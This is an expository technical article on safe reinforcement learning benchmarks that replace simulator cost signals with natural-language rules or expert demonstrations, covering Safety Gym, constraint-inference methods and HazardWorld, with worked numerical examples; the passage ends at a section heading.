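# Safe reinforcement learning benchmarks with natural-language or inferred constraints

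## What a cost signal is, and what replaces it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds constraints, which forbid certain actions or limit how often the agent may take them, however much reward they would bring. For example, a delivery robot should reach the front door without driving through the flower bed, even if that is the shortest route.

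Researchers compare safe reinforcement learning methods on benchmarks, which are shared sets of simulated tasks with fixed scoring. In most of them, the simulator produces a cost in addition to the reward every time the agent breaks a constraint, and the agent can learn to avoid cost much as it learns to seek reward. Outside a simulator, this cost signal rarely exists. People state their rules in words, or just follow them and leave newcomers to infer them. A smaller group of benchmarks reproduces this situation by withholding the cost and giving the agent either a rule in ordinary language or recordings of an expert who obeyed the rule.

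### Reward, cost and budget

At each time step, the simulated world is in some state s, such as the positions of a robot and everything around it. The agent chooses an action a, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward r. The agent's policy π assigns a probability to every action in every state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run from start to finish.

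The usual formal model for constraints is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It adds a cost c at every step, separate from the reward, and a budget d for the total. The task is then to find the policy π that

maximises E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T]

subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d,

where T is the last step and E is the expected value, that is, the average over the trajectories that π produces. Many papers also multiply the terms for step t by γ^t, with γ a little below 1, so that later steps count for less.

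The limit applies to the average cost across trajectories, so a policy may exceed it in one trajectory if it stays far enough below it in others. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) call this a soft constraint in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. A limit of zero makes the constraint hard, because costs are never negative and the average can only be zero if practically every trajectory has zero cost.

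In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei object to subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe step, because a designer can't check in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too severe. A budget lets the designer set the acceptable amount of harm directly.

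### A robot among hazards

Ray and colleagues (2019) made this case in the paper that introduced OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a suite of simulated robot tasks. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and enlarged the suite after the software connecting it to its physics simulator was no longer supported.

Both suites include a task called Goal, in which a robot must drive to a target area that moves elsewhere each time the robot arrives. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page lists eight hazards and one vase at the first level with constraints. The hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive over. The reward at each step is proportional to how much closer the robot has come to the target, with a bonus on arrival. By default in Safety Gym, the cost is 1 if the robot has done something unsafe in that step, such as entering a hazard, and 0 otherwise. Safety-Gymnasium's documentation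 gives a graded formula for hazards, in which the cost grows as the robot nears the centre of the circle. In the sample code in Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* guide, the command that advances the simulation by one step returns the cost to the agent as a separate value, next to the reward.

Ray and colleagues set the budget at 25 for each 1,000-step episode, so the robot may spend an average of 25 steps per episode inside a hazard.

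In Goal, the robot's sensors give it 16 distance readings for the target, 16 for the hazards and 16 for the vase. These readings show where the hazards are, but not that they are bad. The agent gets that information only from the cost signal, and loses it when the designers remove the signal.

Somebody also has to write the cost function and decide what it penalizes. At this level of Goal, the vase's cost is switched off, so even a robot that has learned the task perfectly has no incentive to avoid it. Other rules are harder to express. In one of the tasks that Ji and colleagues built, a pair of robotic hands throws and catches a ball, and the rule restricts the forefinger. A person might say "keep that finger half bent". The programmed version returns a cost of 1 whenever joint 2 or joint 3 leaves the range from 22.5° to 67.5°, or joint 4 leaves the range from −10° to 10°. Writing it required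 knowing how the joints are numbered, how far each can move and which angles to penalize.

Ray and colleagues discuss the criticism that constraints only move the problem, because a designer who can get a reward function wrong can get a cost function wrong too. They answer that techniques for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. They also conjecture that a learned prohibition should carry over to new tasks better than a learned reward, since "do not strike a human" holds whatever the robot is assembling, but the 2019 experiments do not test this.

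### What an algorithm does with the cost

The commonest way to train under a budget is the Lagrangian method. It gives the cost a price, λ, and trains the policy on reward minus λ times cost. The price moves. After each batch of trajectories the algorithm compares the average total cost with the budget and sets

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d)),

where η is a small step size.

Suppose the budget is 25, λ is 0.5 and η is 0.01 (all the numbers here are invented). The robot's average cost in the latest batch is 65, which is 40 over budget, so λ rises by 0.4 to 0.9. This changes the value of a shortcut that clips a hazard for a single step and gains 0.6 in reward. When λ was 0.5, the shortcut was worth 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, and the policy learned to take it. With λ at 0.9, it is worth 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, and the next policy update makes it less likely. If the average cost then drops to 15,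 λ falls to 0.8. A few more batches like that would bring λ below 0.6, and the shortcut would again be worth taking. This is why costs under the Lagrangian method tend to swing around the budget, and Ji and colleagues found larger swings for it than for methods that project each new policy back into the permitted set.

The problem is not easy even when the agent receives the true cost at every step. Across the 18 constrained Safety Gym environments, Ray and colleagues found that the Lagrangian version of PPO, a standard training algorithm, reduced the cost above the limit to 2.6% of plain PPO's, but earned only 24% of its reward. On the Goal task with the simplest robot, the Lagrangian PPO that Ji and colleagues trained still averaged 1.5 times the permitted cost. An agent that breaks a written rule may therefore have misread it, or may have understood it and failed at the optimisation, as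 agents do even when the simulator reports every violation.

Without the cost, the update above cannot run because there is no average cost of 65 to compare with 25, so something else must replace the cost.

### A sentence, or an example

The first substitute is a sentence, x. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) write the cost as C(s, a, x), the cost of action a in state s under rule x. Stepping onto the same square can cost 1 under one sentence and 0 under another. The budget also depends on the sentence. For example, "you may cross the lava five times" identifies lava as the hazard and sets the limit at five. The agent therefore has to work out from the text which events incur a cost and how many of them it may cause.

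Their example of what language saves is the rule "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water". As a formula it reads

Σ_t 1[s_t is lava] × 1[no earlier state is water] = 0,

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Each term of the sum is 1 only when the agent stands on lava at step t and has not yet been to the water. Most people could write the sentence, and few could write the sum. Yang and colleagues do assume that each sentence corresponds to one specific cost function. That is a generous assumption about ordinary language ("don't get too close to the television" names no distance), though without something like it nobody could score the agent.

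The second substitute is a set of expert demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories of someone assumed to have obeyed the rule. Demonstrations suit rules that people follow but would struggle to state. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers, who choose their speed and following distance according to traffic, weather and custom.

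Estimating the rule from such recordings is called constraint inference. The survey by Liu and colleagues illustrates it on a grid where an agent looks for the shortest path to a goal. The agent first plans the direct route, but the expert took a detour. The agent therefore marks the region that its own route crossed and the expert avoided as forbidden, then plans again. It repeats these steps until its route matches the expert's. Methods that alternate between estimating the constraint and training a policy under it are called inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL).

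An expert's detour is evidence of a constraint only if the agent knows that the direct route would have earned more reward. Otherwise, the expert may have just preferred the longer route. Because many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same behaviour, ICRL methods usually assume that the agent already knows the reward.

### Who keeps the score

A benchmark that withholds the cost from the agent still needs it to check whether the agent obeyed the constraint. Recordings of real drivers do not allow this check, because nobody knows exactly which constraints the drivers were following. Liu and colleagues therefore added their own constraints to their benchmark's simulator. They trained expert agents on the resulting cost with a Lagrangian method, recorded the experts' trajectories and, for the standard dataset, left out those that violated the constraint. The learner receives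 these recordings but not the true constraint, which is used for scoring. Liu and colleagues do not guarantee that the experts earn the highest possible reward, so some detours in the data may be due to the experts' lack of skill rather than the constraint.

Three measures recur in the scoring. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, the violation rate is the share of trajectories in which the policy breaks the true constraint, and the feasible reward is the reward the agent collects before its first violation. Yang and colleagues use excess cost, which is the average total cost minus the budget, or zero if that difference is negative.

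Take five invented trajectories of four steps each.

| Trajectory | Reward per step | Cost per step | Total reward | Feasible reward | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Trajectories 2 and 4 break the rule, so the violation rate is 2/5, or 40%. The average total reward is 24/5 = 4.8, but the average feasible reward is 12/5 = 2.4. Trajectory 4 has the highest total reward but adds nothing to the feasible reward because it breaks the rule on its first step. The average total cost is 5/5 = 1, so the excess cost is 1 if the budget is zero.

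If the budget is raised to 1, the excess cost falls to zero and the policy looks safe, even though trajectories 2 and 4 had costs of 2 and 3. This happens because the three harmless trajectories bring the average cost down to the budget. Calculating the excess for each trajectory before averaging would give (1 + 2)/5 = 0.6. A policy can therefore have an excess cost near zero and still produce many bad trajectories, so the violation rate is worth checking wherever a paper reports one.

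A robot that never moves can score zero on both violation rate and excess cost, and so can one that has wrongly inferred that most of the room is off limits. Only reward distinguishes these two from a robot that has learned the rule, and low reward can have other causes, such as a weak training algorithm.

All three measures describe a policy when it is evaluated. Ray and colleagues also recommend counting every unsafe training step, because a robot learning in the real world would do its damage during training. Their budget of 25 per 1,000 steps corresponds to a rate of 0.025 over all of training.

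A benchmark may withhold the true cost from the agent at one stage and supply it at another. In Safety Gym, the agent receives it throughout policy training. In HazardWorld, built by Yang and colleagues, the true cost first provides labels for teaching one part of the agent to read the sentences, and that part's predictions then replace the true cost while the policy trains. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, the true cost shapes the experts' behaviour and reaches the learner only through recordings of that behaviour. An agent that received the true cost during policy training might behave well by following that number, with little need to read the sentence. For any benchmark of this kind, good behaviour is evidence of a learned rule only if the reader knows which agents or components receive the true cost in pre-training, policy training and testing.

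## Inferring forbidden places from demonstrations, 2018 to 2021

Robotics researchers had been inferring particular kinds of constraint from demonstrations for years, such as geometric constraints on a robot's movements. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) built a more general algorithm in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. It is based on the idea that if an expert passes up a better route, something on that route is probably forbidden. The algorithm is given recordings of an expert travelling from a start to a goal, a description of how the robot can move, and what the expert was trying to minimise, such as the length of the path. It uses these to infer the forbidden area, which is the only unknown.

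If the expert took the shortest safe path, then every shorter path that the robot could physically have followed must enter the forbidden area. The algorithm generates these shorter paths by random sampling and divides the space into cells. It then searches for a way to label the cells so that every cell on an expert's path is safe and every shorter path contains at least one unsafe cell.

The shorter paths greatly narrow the search. A 5 × 5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden area has 2²⁵ possible sets of unsafe cells, or about 34 million. After four demonstrations, 256 of them remain if the learner only marks the visited cells as safe, and three remain if it also uses the shorter paths. Further demonstrations can't rule out any of these three, because two cells are still in doubt and no shorter path passes through just one of them. The learner can conclude only that at least one of the two is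 unsafe.

If a path is shorter than the expert's, at least one of its cells must be unsafe, but the learner can't tell which. To identify it, the learner must already know that every other cell on the path is safe, so the robot must be able to reach the unsafe cell from a safe one in a single step. Chou and colleagues prove from this that the learner can be certain that a cell is unsafe only if it lies within one step of the forbidden area's edge. The interior stays unknown, but this doesn't matter for a robot that can't jump over the edge. If the aim is a short path, an expert who drives in a straight line shows that the cells on the line are safe but gives no evidence of unsafe ones, because no shorter path exists.

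People don't drive perfect paths, so when Chou and colleagues used recordings of people steering a simulated car, they treated an alternative path as certainly unsafe only if it was more than 10% better than the driver's. Smaller improvements meant a lower probability, so a path 5% better had a 50% chance of being unsafe.

The 2018 algorithm's grid of cells becomes unmanageable as the number of dimensions grows. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) replaced the grid with a formula for the safe set, whose parameters the learner estimates. The 2018 algorithm also has no ranking of its own for the remaining candidates, so the designer has to supply any preference, such as for smooth or connected areas.

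### A probability for every route

Scobee and Sastry (2019) rank candidate constraints by how probable each makes the demonstrations, and choose the highest-ranked one. Their paper, *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, appeared at ICLR in 2020.

For this they need a probability for every trajectory, and they take it from the maximum-entropy model. Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced that model in 2008 for inverse reinforcement learning, the task of working out a reward from behaviour. In a world where every action has a fixed outcome, a trajectory τ has probability

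P(τ) = e^(βR(τ)) / Z,

where R(τ) is its total reward and Z is the sum of e^(βR) over all permitted trajectories. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Forbidden trajectories have probability zero. The number β describes how skilled the expert is. At β = 0 the expert picks trajectories at random, and as β grows it settles on the best one. For a given average reward, no other distribution is more spread out, so the model builds in no preference between trajectories that earn the same.

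In an invented example, three routes lead to a goal. Route A takes two steps, B and C take four each, and every step has a reward of −1. With β = 1, the three terms in Z are e⁻² ≈ 0.135 for A and e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018 each for B and C. An expert demonstrates route B. The table gives the probability of each route under four possible constraints. The last column is the increase in the natural logarithm of B's probability, in nats.

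| Forbidden | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Gain per demonstration of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0 |
| C | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0 | 0.11 |
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.55 |
| A and C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.24 |

If nothing is forbidden, the expert has only about a one in nine chance of choosing B. Forbidding A makes B an ordinary choice. Forbidding C alone barely raises the chance of B, because few experts would have used C anyway. The model thus quantifies the intuition that skipping the shortcut suggests a constraint.

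The method can also mistake a safe route for a forbidden one. Suppose all ten demonstrations use B. Forbidding A raises their joint log-likelihood by 15.5 nats. Forbidding C as well adds another 6.9, which makes the demonstrations 1,024 times as probable as when only A is forbidden. The model assumes that an expert chooses between two equally good routes with equal probability, so ten uses of B in a row would be very unlikely if C were allowed. But an expert may just have a habit, and a trained policy that has settled on one route will repeat it in every recording. More demonstrations of this kind strengthen the inference that C is forbidden, even if it is safe.

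### Why the likelihood always favours more constraints

The same pattern holds for any number of trajectories. If C is a set of constraints that no demonstration breaks, then the likelihood of N demonstrations under C is

P(D | C) = [e^(βR(τ₁)) × … × e^(βR(τ_N))] / Z(C)^N.

The rewards in the numerator are fixed, so C can change only the denominator. Let p be the total probability, before C applies, of the trajectories that C rules out. Removing them leaves Z(C) = Z × (1 − p), and each demonstration becomes 1/(1 − p) times as probable. For route A, p is 0.787, so the factor is 4.69 and its logarithm is 1.55, as shown in the table.

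Finding the most likely constraint therefore means finding the one that removes the most probability without ruling out any demonstration, so adding a constraint that no expert broke never lowers the likelihood. Scobee and Sastry point out that if the learner may forbid any set of states and actions, the best choice is to forbid everything that the demonstrations don't contain. This is the extreme case of an over-large constraint, because a robot that obeyed it could only copy the demonstrations.

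The likelihood alone doesn't stop the learner from adding too many constraints, so it needs some other limit. One option is to have it choose from a list of plausible constraints. Another is to penalize each constraint, so that the learner adds one only if it explains enough. With a penalty of 1 nat per demonstration, the learner in the example would forbid A but not C. With a penalty of 0.5, it would forbid both. The lower penalty is right if C is really forbidden and the higher one if C is safe, but the demonstrations are the same in both cases, so the learner can't work out the right penalty from them. Formal results on when demonstrations are enough to identify the constraint appeared from 2023 on.

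### The greedy search

Scobee and Sastry chose a third remedy, adding constraints one at a time and stopping early. Each candidate constraint forbids a single state, a single action, or a single feature, such as a particular cell colour.

1. Calculate, for each candidate, the share of trajectories that would touch it at least once under the constraints found so far.
2. Discard any candidate that a demonstration touches.
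3. Forbid the remaining candidate with the largest share.
4. Measure how much closer the model's distribution over trajectories has come to that of the demonstrations. Stop, without keeping the last constraint, if the improvement is no larger than a threshold.

The first step needs a small change to the standard calculation, which counts every visit to a cell. A trajectory that crosses the same cell three times would count three times, although forbidding the cell removes only one trajectory.

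Finding the best combination of constraints would take too long on all but small problems, so the greedy search approximates it. After i rounds, it has removed at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i of the probability that the best possible choice of i constraints would remove. This bound is 75% after two rounds and never falls below 63%.

The distance in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In the three-route example, it starts at 2.24, falls to 0.69 when A is forbidden, and reaches zero when C is also forbidden. Forbidding C therefore reduces the divergence by 0.69, well above the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry settled on, so their search would forbid it. The result would be the same after one demonstration or ten, because the divergence depends on the mix of trajectories, not on how many there are.

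The threshold has more effect on a larger grid, because most single cells account for only a small share of the trajectories. Scobee and Sastry tested the search on a 9 × 9 grid where the agent can also move diagonally, and they chose which cells, actions and features to forbid. From 100 simulated demonstrations, the search recovered constraints of all three kinds. The share of selected constraints that were false fell as they added demonstrations and rose when they lowered the threshold.

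The search also missed a true constraint. The designers had forbidden diagonal moves up and to the left, but the goal lies to the right of the start, so hardly any sensible agent would have made such a move anyway. Its absence from the demonstrations therefore gave little evidence of a rule. The omission does no harm on this task, but if the start and goal were swapped, an agent relying on the inferred constraints could break the rule immediately.

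For a second test, 16 volunteers walked across a floor with an obstacle in the middle. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into squares one foot wide and ran the same search. It marked some but not all of the obstacle's squares, and wrongly marked three squares elsewhere. The obstacle squares it marked were enough to make the whole obstacle an unlikely place to walk.

Both tests needed experts who never make mistakes. If one demonstration out of a hundred enters a forbidden cell, step 2 removes that cell from the list, even if the other 99 avoid it.

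The probability formula is also exact only when actions have fixed outcomes. When chance affects outcomes, the formula treats a lucky outcome as something the expert chose. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) instead uses a version of the model called maximum causal entropy, which separates the expert's choices from the chance events that follow them.

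### A neural network instead of a list

A list of candidate constraints works for a grid, but not for a robot whose position and joint angles can take any value. One solution is to divide the robot's possible states into grid cells. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) does this for a two-dimensional pendulum system, and the inferred constraints transferred well to the original continuous system. However, the number of cells multiplies with each added dimension, and commonly used simulated robots have dozens of dimensions.

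*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020, usually cited in later work under Malik's name) replaces the list with a neural network ζ. The network takes a state and an action and returns a number between 0 and 1, where values near 1 mean "allowed" and values near 0 mean "forbidden". The value for a whole trajectory, ζ(τ), is the product over its steps, so a single forbidden step brings it close to zero. Small reductions also compound, so a 200-step trajectory with a value of 0.99 at each step scores only 0.13.

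This number replaces the yes-or-no test in the maximum-entropy model. With θ for the network's adjustable weights, the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations becomes

L(θ) = average of [βR(τ) + log ζ(τ)] over the demonstrations − log ∫ e^(βR(τ)) ζ(τ) dτ.

The integral is Z again, now with each trajectory weighted by how far the network allows it. To improve the network, the algorithm needs the gradient of L, which gives the direction in which to adjust θ. The reward term doesn't depend on θ and drops out. For the integral, the identity ∇ζ = ζ∇log ζ gives

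∇ log Z = ∫ [e^(βR(τ)) ζ(τ) / Z] ∇log ζ(τ) dτ.

The expression in square brackets is the probability of τ under the current constraint. The integral is therefore an average over the trajectories of a policy that obeys this constraint, and the gradient is a difference between two averages:

∇L = (average of ∇log ζ over the expert's trajectories) − (average of ∇log ζ over the policy's trajectories).

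Each update makes the network more permissive where the expert goes and less permissive where the policy goes. The two effects cancel where both go equally often. In the three-route example, an unconstrained policy uses A 79% of the time and the expert never does, so the updates push A most strongly towards "forbidden". Once the policy stops using A, it divides its trips between B and C, and the updates push C towards "forbidden". The network follows the same logic as the greedy search and has the same weakness.

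Training alternates between two steps. First, a policy trains with PPO and the Lagrangian method on the known reward, with 1 − ζ as the learned cost and a budget close to zero. Then the algorithm compares that policy's trajectories with the expert's and updates the network. Because training a policy is slow, Anwar and colleagues update the network up to ten times on the same batch of trajectories. Each time, they correct for the trajectories having come from a policy trained under an older version of the constraint, and they stop early if the new constraint has moved too far from the old one. In a separate test on one of their robots, both the correction and the early stop proved important.

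To keep the network from forbidding everything the expert didn't do, Anwar and colleagues subtract a penalty,

δ × the sum of |1 − ζ(τ)| over the expert's and the policy's trajectories,

which is smallest when the network allows everything. The weight δ was 0.5 or 0.6 in their experiments. This is a price on constraints once more, and the designer still has to set it.

The experiments also do not match the derivation. The gradient assumes a policy that spreads over all good trajectories. The entropy bonus, an extra reward for variety, is supposed to produce that spread, but the settings list it as zero for every environment. Without it, nothing in the training objective keeps a policy from settling on one of two equally good routes. Whether the network forbids C may depend on which route the policy found.

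### Good behaviour with the wrong constraint

Anwar and colleagues built three environments to test whether their agents would learn to behave like the expert. In LapGridWorld, an agent moves around a rectangular track and earns 3 points each time it moves onto a tile with a dollar sign. It is meant to go clockwise, but an agent that only maximises reward steps back and forth at a single tile and collects more than the expert does. The other two environments use standard simulated robots: the two-legged HalfCheetah (18 state variables) and the four-legged Ant (113). Each earns reward for distance covered in either direction, and running backwards is easier for both. The true constraint forbids them to go further back than x = −3.

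The learner received one demonstration for the track, ten for HalfCheetah and 45 for Ant. It never received the true constraint, which was used only for scoring. Anwar and colleagues measured the average number of violations per step and the reward collected in a version of the environment that ends the episode at the first violation. This reward measure closely resembles the feasible reward of the later benchmark.

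They compared their method with two baselines they built. The first trains an ordinary classifier to tell expert trajectories from those of an unconstrained agent, and uses it as the constraint. The second adapts GAIL, an imitation method that trains a network to distinguish the expert from the learner while training the learner to become indistinguishable from the expert. To make the comparison fair, they also gave the adapted version the known reward. It and their own method both matched the expert in all three environments, while the ordinary classifier did much worse.

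Judged by behaviour alone, the adapted GAIL had learned the rule. Anwar and colleagues then applied the constraints learned on Ant to two new agents: an Ant with two legs disabled, and Point, a simple robot that earns reward for circling the origin at a distance of 10 units. Point's circular path crosses the forbidden zone. Neither agent had new demonstrations to learn from.

This time only the agents trained under Anwar and colleagues' constraint reached the expert's level. Under the two baselines' constraints, the new agents never broke the rule, but they earned less than an agent that ignored it and had its episodes cut short. Anwar and colleagues conclude that both baselines had forbidden too much. This had not hurt performance on the original task because the expert's route was still open, but it immediately blocked a new robot that took a different route.

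That makes transfer a much more revealing test than performance on the original task, and the result is the best evidence from these years that a learner had inferred something close to the rule. The test is still an easy one, because the boundary stays at x = −3 and only the agent changes. Point's state has little in common with Ant's, so for that transfer Anwar and colleagues also had to retrain the network on Ant's x and y coordinates alone. This limited the learner to rules about position, which ruled out most of the wrong answers in advance.

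### What the learner must already know

All of these methods take the reward as given. Suppose route A in the earlier example runs over rough ground, and the expert counts each step on it as −2 instead of −1. All three routes are then worth −4 to the expert, who takes each with probability one third. A demonstration of B is no longer evidence against A in particular, but a learner that still uses −1 for every step will forbid A anyway, with the same 1.55 nats of confidence.

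Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward and assumes there are no constraints. This problem is also ambiguous, because every behaviour is optimal if the reward is always zero. Chou and colleagues considered treating a constraint as a penalty in the reward, but rejected the idea because the learner could not tell whether the expert had turned aside to avoid the penalty or to improve the path, and because the inferred rule would be hard to transfer to a task with different goals.

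Anwar and colleagues argue that it is reasonable in practice to assume the reward is known, because most tasks have the form "do this while not doing these other things", and the first half is usually easy to write down. In their own track environment, however, the reward was badly designed, so an agent can collect it by stepping back and forth at a dollar tile. This behavior is not dangerous, but the inferred constraint rules it out and so corrects for the faulty reward. The correction is useful there, but the learner cannot distinguish a rule that the expert obeyed from a mistake in the reward it was given.

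Scobee and Sastry used a better method for their volunteers. They first recorded people crossing the same floor without the obstacle, estimated the reward from those walks, and then looked for constraints. This requires observing the experts both with and without the rule, which is rarely possible for drivers on a public road. Even so, *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still makes the assumption.

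### Every group with its own test

By 2021 there were several methods for inferring constraints and no way to say which was best.

| Work | Tasks | Demonstrations | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues | 5 × 5 grid, simple moving robots, simulated car, hilly terrain | four on the grid, one on the terrain | number of candidates left, errors in the map of unsafe cells |
| Scobee and Sastry | 9 × 9 grid, people walking round an obstacle | 100 on the grid, walks by 16 volunteers | share of false constraints, KL divergence |
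| Anwar and colleagues | LapGridWorld, HalfCheetah, Ant | 1, 10 and 45 | reward up to the first violation, violations per step |

No two papers share a task or a measure. Scobee and Sastry compared the inferred constraints with the true ones, while Anwar and colleagues measured how agents behaved under the inferred constraints. The adapted GAIL shows that a method can lead to good behavior even when it infers the constraints badly. Anwar and colleagues also didn't run the greedy search on their track, although the track is small enough for it, so the two maximum-entropy methods were never compared on the same task.

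In the paper introducing their benchmark, Liu and colleagues trace the problem to the environments available to researchers. These were designed for control, and each group picked a few and added its own constraints, often on small grids without randomness. The environments also came without demonstrations, so each group produced its own experts, and readers couldn't tell whether a good score reflected a better method or cleaner demonstrations.

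## HazardWorld: rules written by people, 2020 to 2021

In constraint inference, the learner reconstructs an unstated rule. When someone states the rule, the learner must instead connect the words to things the agent can see and do. Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt at this in *Guiding Safe Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Structured Language Constraints*. They observed that people can fairly easily say what an agent should not do, whereas writing a good reward function takes expertise and often has to be repeated for each new task.

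Prakash and colleagues give their agent a constraint in structured language, which is simpler and more regular than ordinary English. A separate network, the constraint checker, judges whether the agent's trajectory has violated the constraint. Violations become negative rewards, so the agent has a single number to maximise and can be trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The team reports that the agent solved its tasks while following the constraints and could transfer these skills to other tasks.

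The checker learns to recognize violations from labelled examples. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) points out that these labels require the true cost, which many tasks don't supply. Yang and colleagues object to another part of the design, which converts violations into negative reward. This has the weakness of fixed penalties that Ray and colleagues described. It also mixes what the agent has learned about the rule with what it has learned about the task, which makes the rule hard to reuse when the task changes. Yang and colleagues wanted to keep the two separate and to test agents on rules that people had written in their own words.

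### A grid of lava, water and grass

The HazardWorld benchmark has a grid version and a robot version. The grid measures 13 × 13 squares including the walls, with a new random layout for every episode. It contains a ball, a box and a key, worth 1, 2 and 3 points, and scattered squares of lava, water and grass. The agent moves up, down, left or right, sees only a 7 × 7 area, and has at most 200 steps.

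Lava, water and grass are all harmless until a sentence says otherwise. Each episode comes with one sentence, which makes one of the materials dangerous, and the agent incurs a cost of 1 when it breaks the rule. The sentences express three kinds of rule:

- Budgetary rules limit how often the agent may step on a material, as in "You can get in lava, but only once."
- Relational rules set a minimum distance, as in "Always stay 1 step away from lava."
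- Sequential rules make a material dangerous after some event, as in "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass."

The robot version uses Safety Gym, with five kinds of object that a sentence can put off limits: hazards, vases, pillars, buttons and moving cubes called gremlins. At each step the robot receives 109 numbers, including its position, speed and distances to the objects. It has two controls, one to drive forward and one to turn. Reaching a goal earns 4 points and bumping into a forbidden object costs 1. The sentences usually describe objects by their appearance. In "Once a purple box gets touched dark blue circles are disallowed", the purple box is a gremlin and the dark blue circles are hazards, so the agent can't rely on the simulator's names for objects.

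### Instructions for a friend

Yang and colleagues collected the sentences through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a picture of the environment and a few facts, such as "Dangerous Block: lava" and "Number of Times: 5", then wrote what a friend crossing the grid would need to know. One wrote "Lava hurts a lot, but you have special shoes" and then allowed five steps on the lava.

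This procedure solves the scoring problem because the researchers chose each constraint before anyone put it into words. They know the material and limit that go with each sentence without having to interpret it.

The grid version has 984 sentences, of which 432 are budgetary, 262 relational and 290 sequential. The sentences average 9.4 words and use only 526 different words in total. The robot version has 2,381 sentences. Yang and colleagues spent about $1,500 on the two versions together.

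Each version uses 80% of its sentences for training and 20% for testing. The grid version has 787 training sentences with 10,000 random maps and 197 test sentences with 5,000 other maps. The robot version has 1,905 training sentences with 10,000 maps and 476 test sentences with 1,000 maps.

The reward also changes at test time. In the grid, the key goes from +3 to −3, so the agent must now avoid it, and the maximum reward falls from 6 to 3. In the robot version, each test map has four more goals, which raises the maximum to 20. An agent that has not learned the rule separately from how to collect reward may lose both when it has to learn a new way to collect reward.

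### From a sentence to a map

Yang and colleagues built an agent for HazardWorld and named it POLCO, for Policy Optimization with Language Constraints. Its constraint interpreter translates the sentence into a number and a map of forbidden squares, and its policy network uses both to choose actions.

The interpreter reads the sentence with an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory. The LSTM condenses the sentence into five numbers, which the interpreter attaches to each of the 49 squares in view, alongside three numbers that describe what is on the square. From these it calculates the probability that each square is forbidden. The probabilities form the constraint mask, a 7 × 7 grid with values near 1 on forbidden squares and near 0 elsewhere. A second LSTM reads the same sentence and predicts the budget.

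Sequential rules require another LSTM to track what the agent has seen and visited, because a square that is safe now may be forbidden later. If the rule is to avoid grass after water, the mask should stay blank until the agent touches water and then mark the grass.

The policy network also receives a budget mask. On every forbidden square, this mask holds

cost so far − predicted budget,

and on every other square it holds zero. A negative number means that the agent still has visits left, and a positive number means that it has used too many. Finally, the network receives the predicted budget once more, rounded down, shortly before it chooses an action. Yang and colleagues added this because the earlier layers tended to weaken the signal.

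The robot version has no grid to map, so the interpreter predicts only the type of object the sentence forbids and the budget. The policy has to find the objects with its distance sensors. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the policy has no input for the distance in a relational rule such as "Three feet is the minimum distance to all the dark blue circles."

### One sentence through an episode

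For example, the rule might be "You can get in lava, but only once", with lava on three of the 49 squares in view (the numbers in this example are invented). A good interpreter assigns values near 1 to those three squares and near 0 to the other 46. It predicts a budget of 1.1, close to the true value of 1.

The agent has not touched lava yet, so the three squares in the budget mask hold 0 − 1.1 = −1.1. The key lies behind a strip of lava and the way around is long, so a trained policy may cross. When the agent steps onto a square that the constraint mask marks, POLCO adds 1 to its own count of the cost, and the lava squares then hold 1 − 1.1 = −0.1. On the way to the box, the agent reaches lava again. A second crossing would raise the value to 0.9, above zero, so the policy should go around. If it does, the total cost is 1 and the excess cost is zero.

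If the interpreter had predicted 0.9 instead of 1.1, the error would be no larger, but 0.9 rounds down to 0, and the lava squares would reach +0.1 after a single crossing. Both inputs would then indicate that even the first crossing breaks the rule, so a cautious policy would leave the key behind, committing no violation but losing 3 points.

The interpreter would make a worse mistake if it marked water instead of lava. The policy could then avoid all water and cross lava any number of times, while its own count of violations stayed at zero. Nothing would correct the error during policy training and testing, because the count comes from the same mask.

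### Training the reader before the walker

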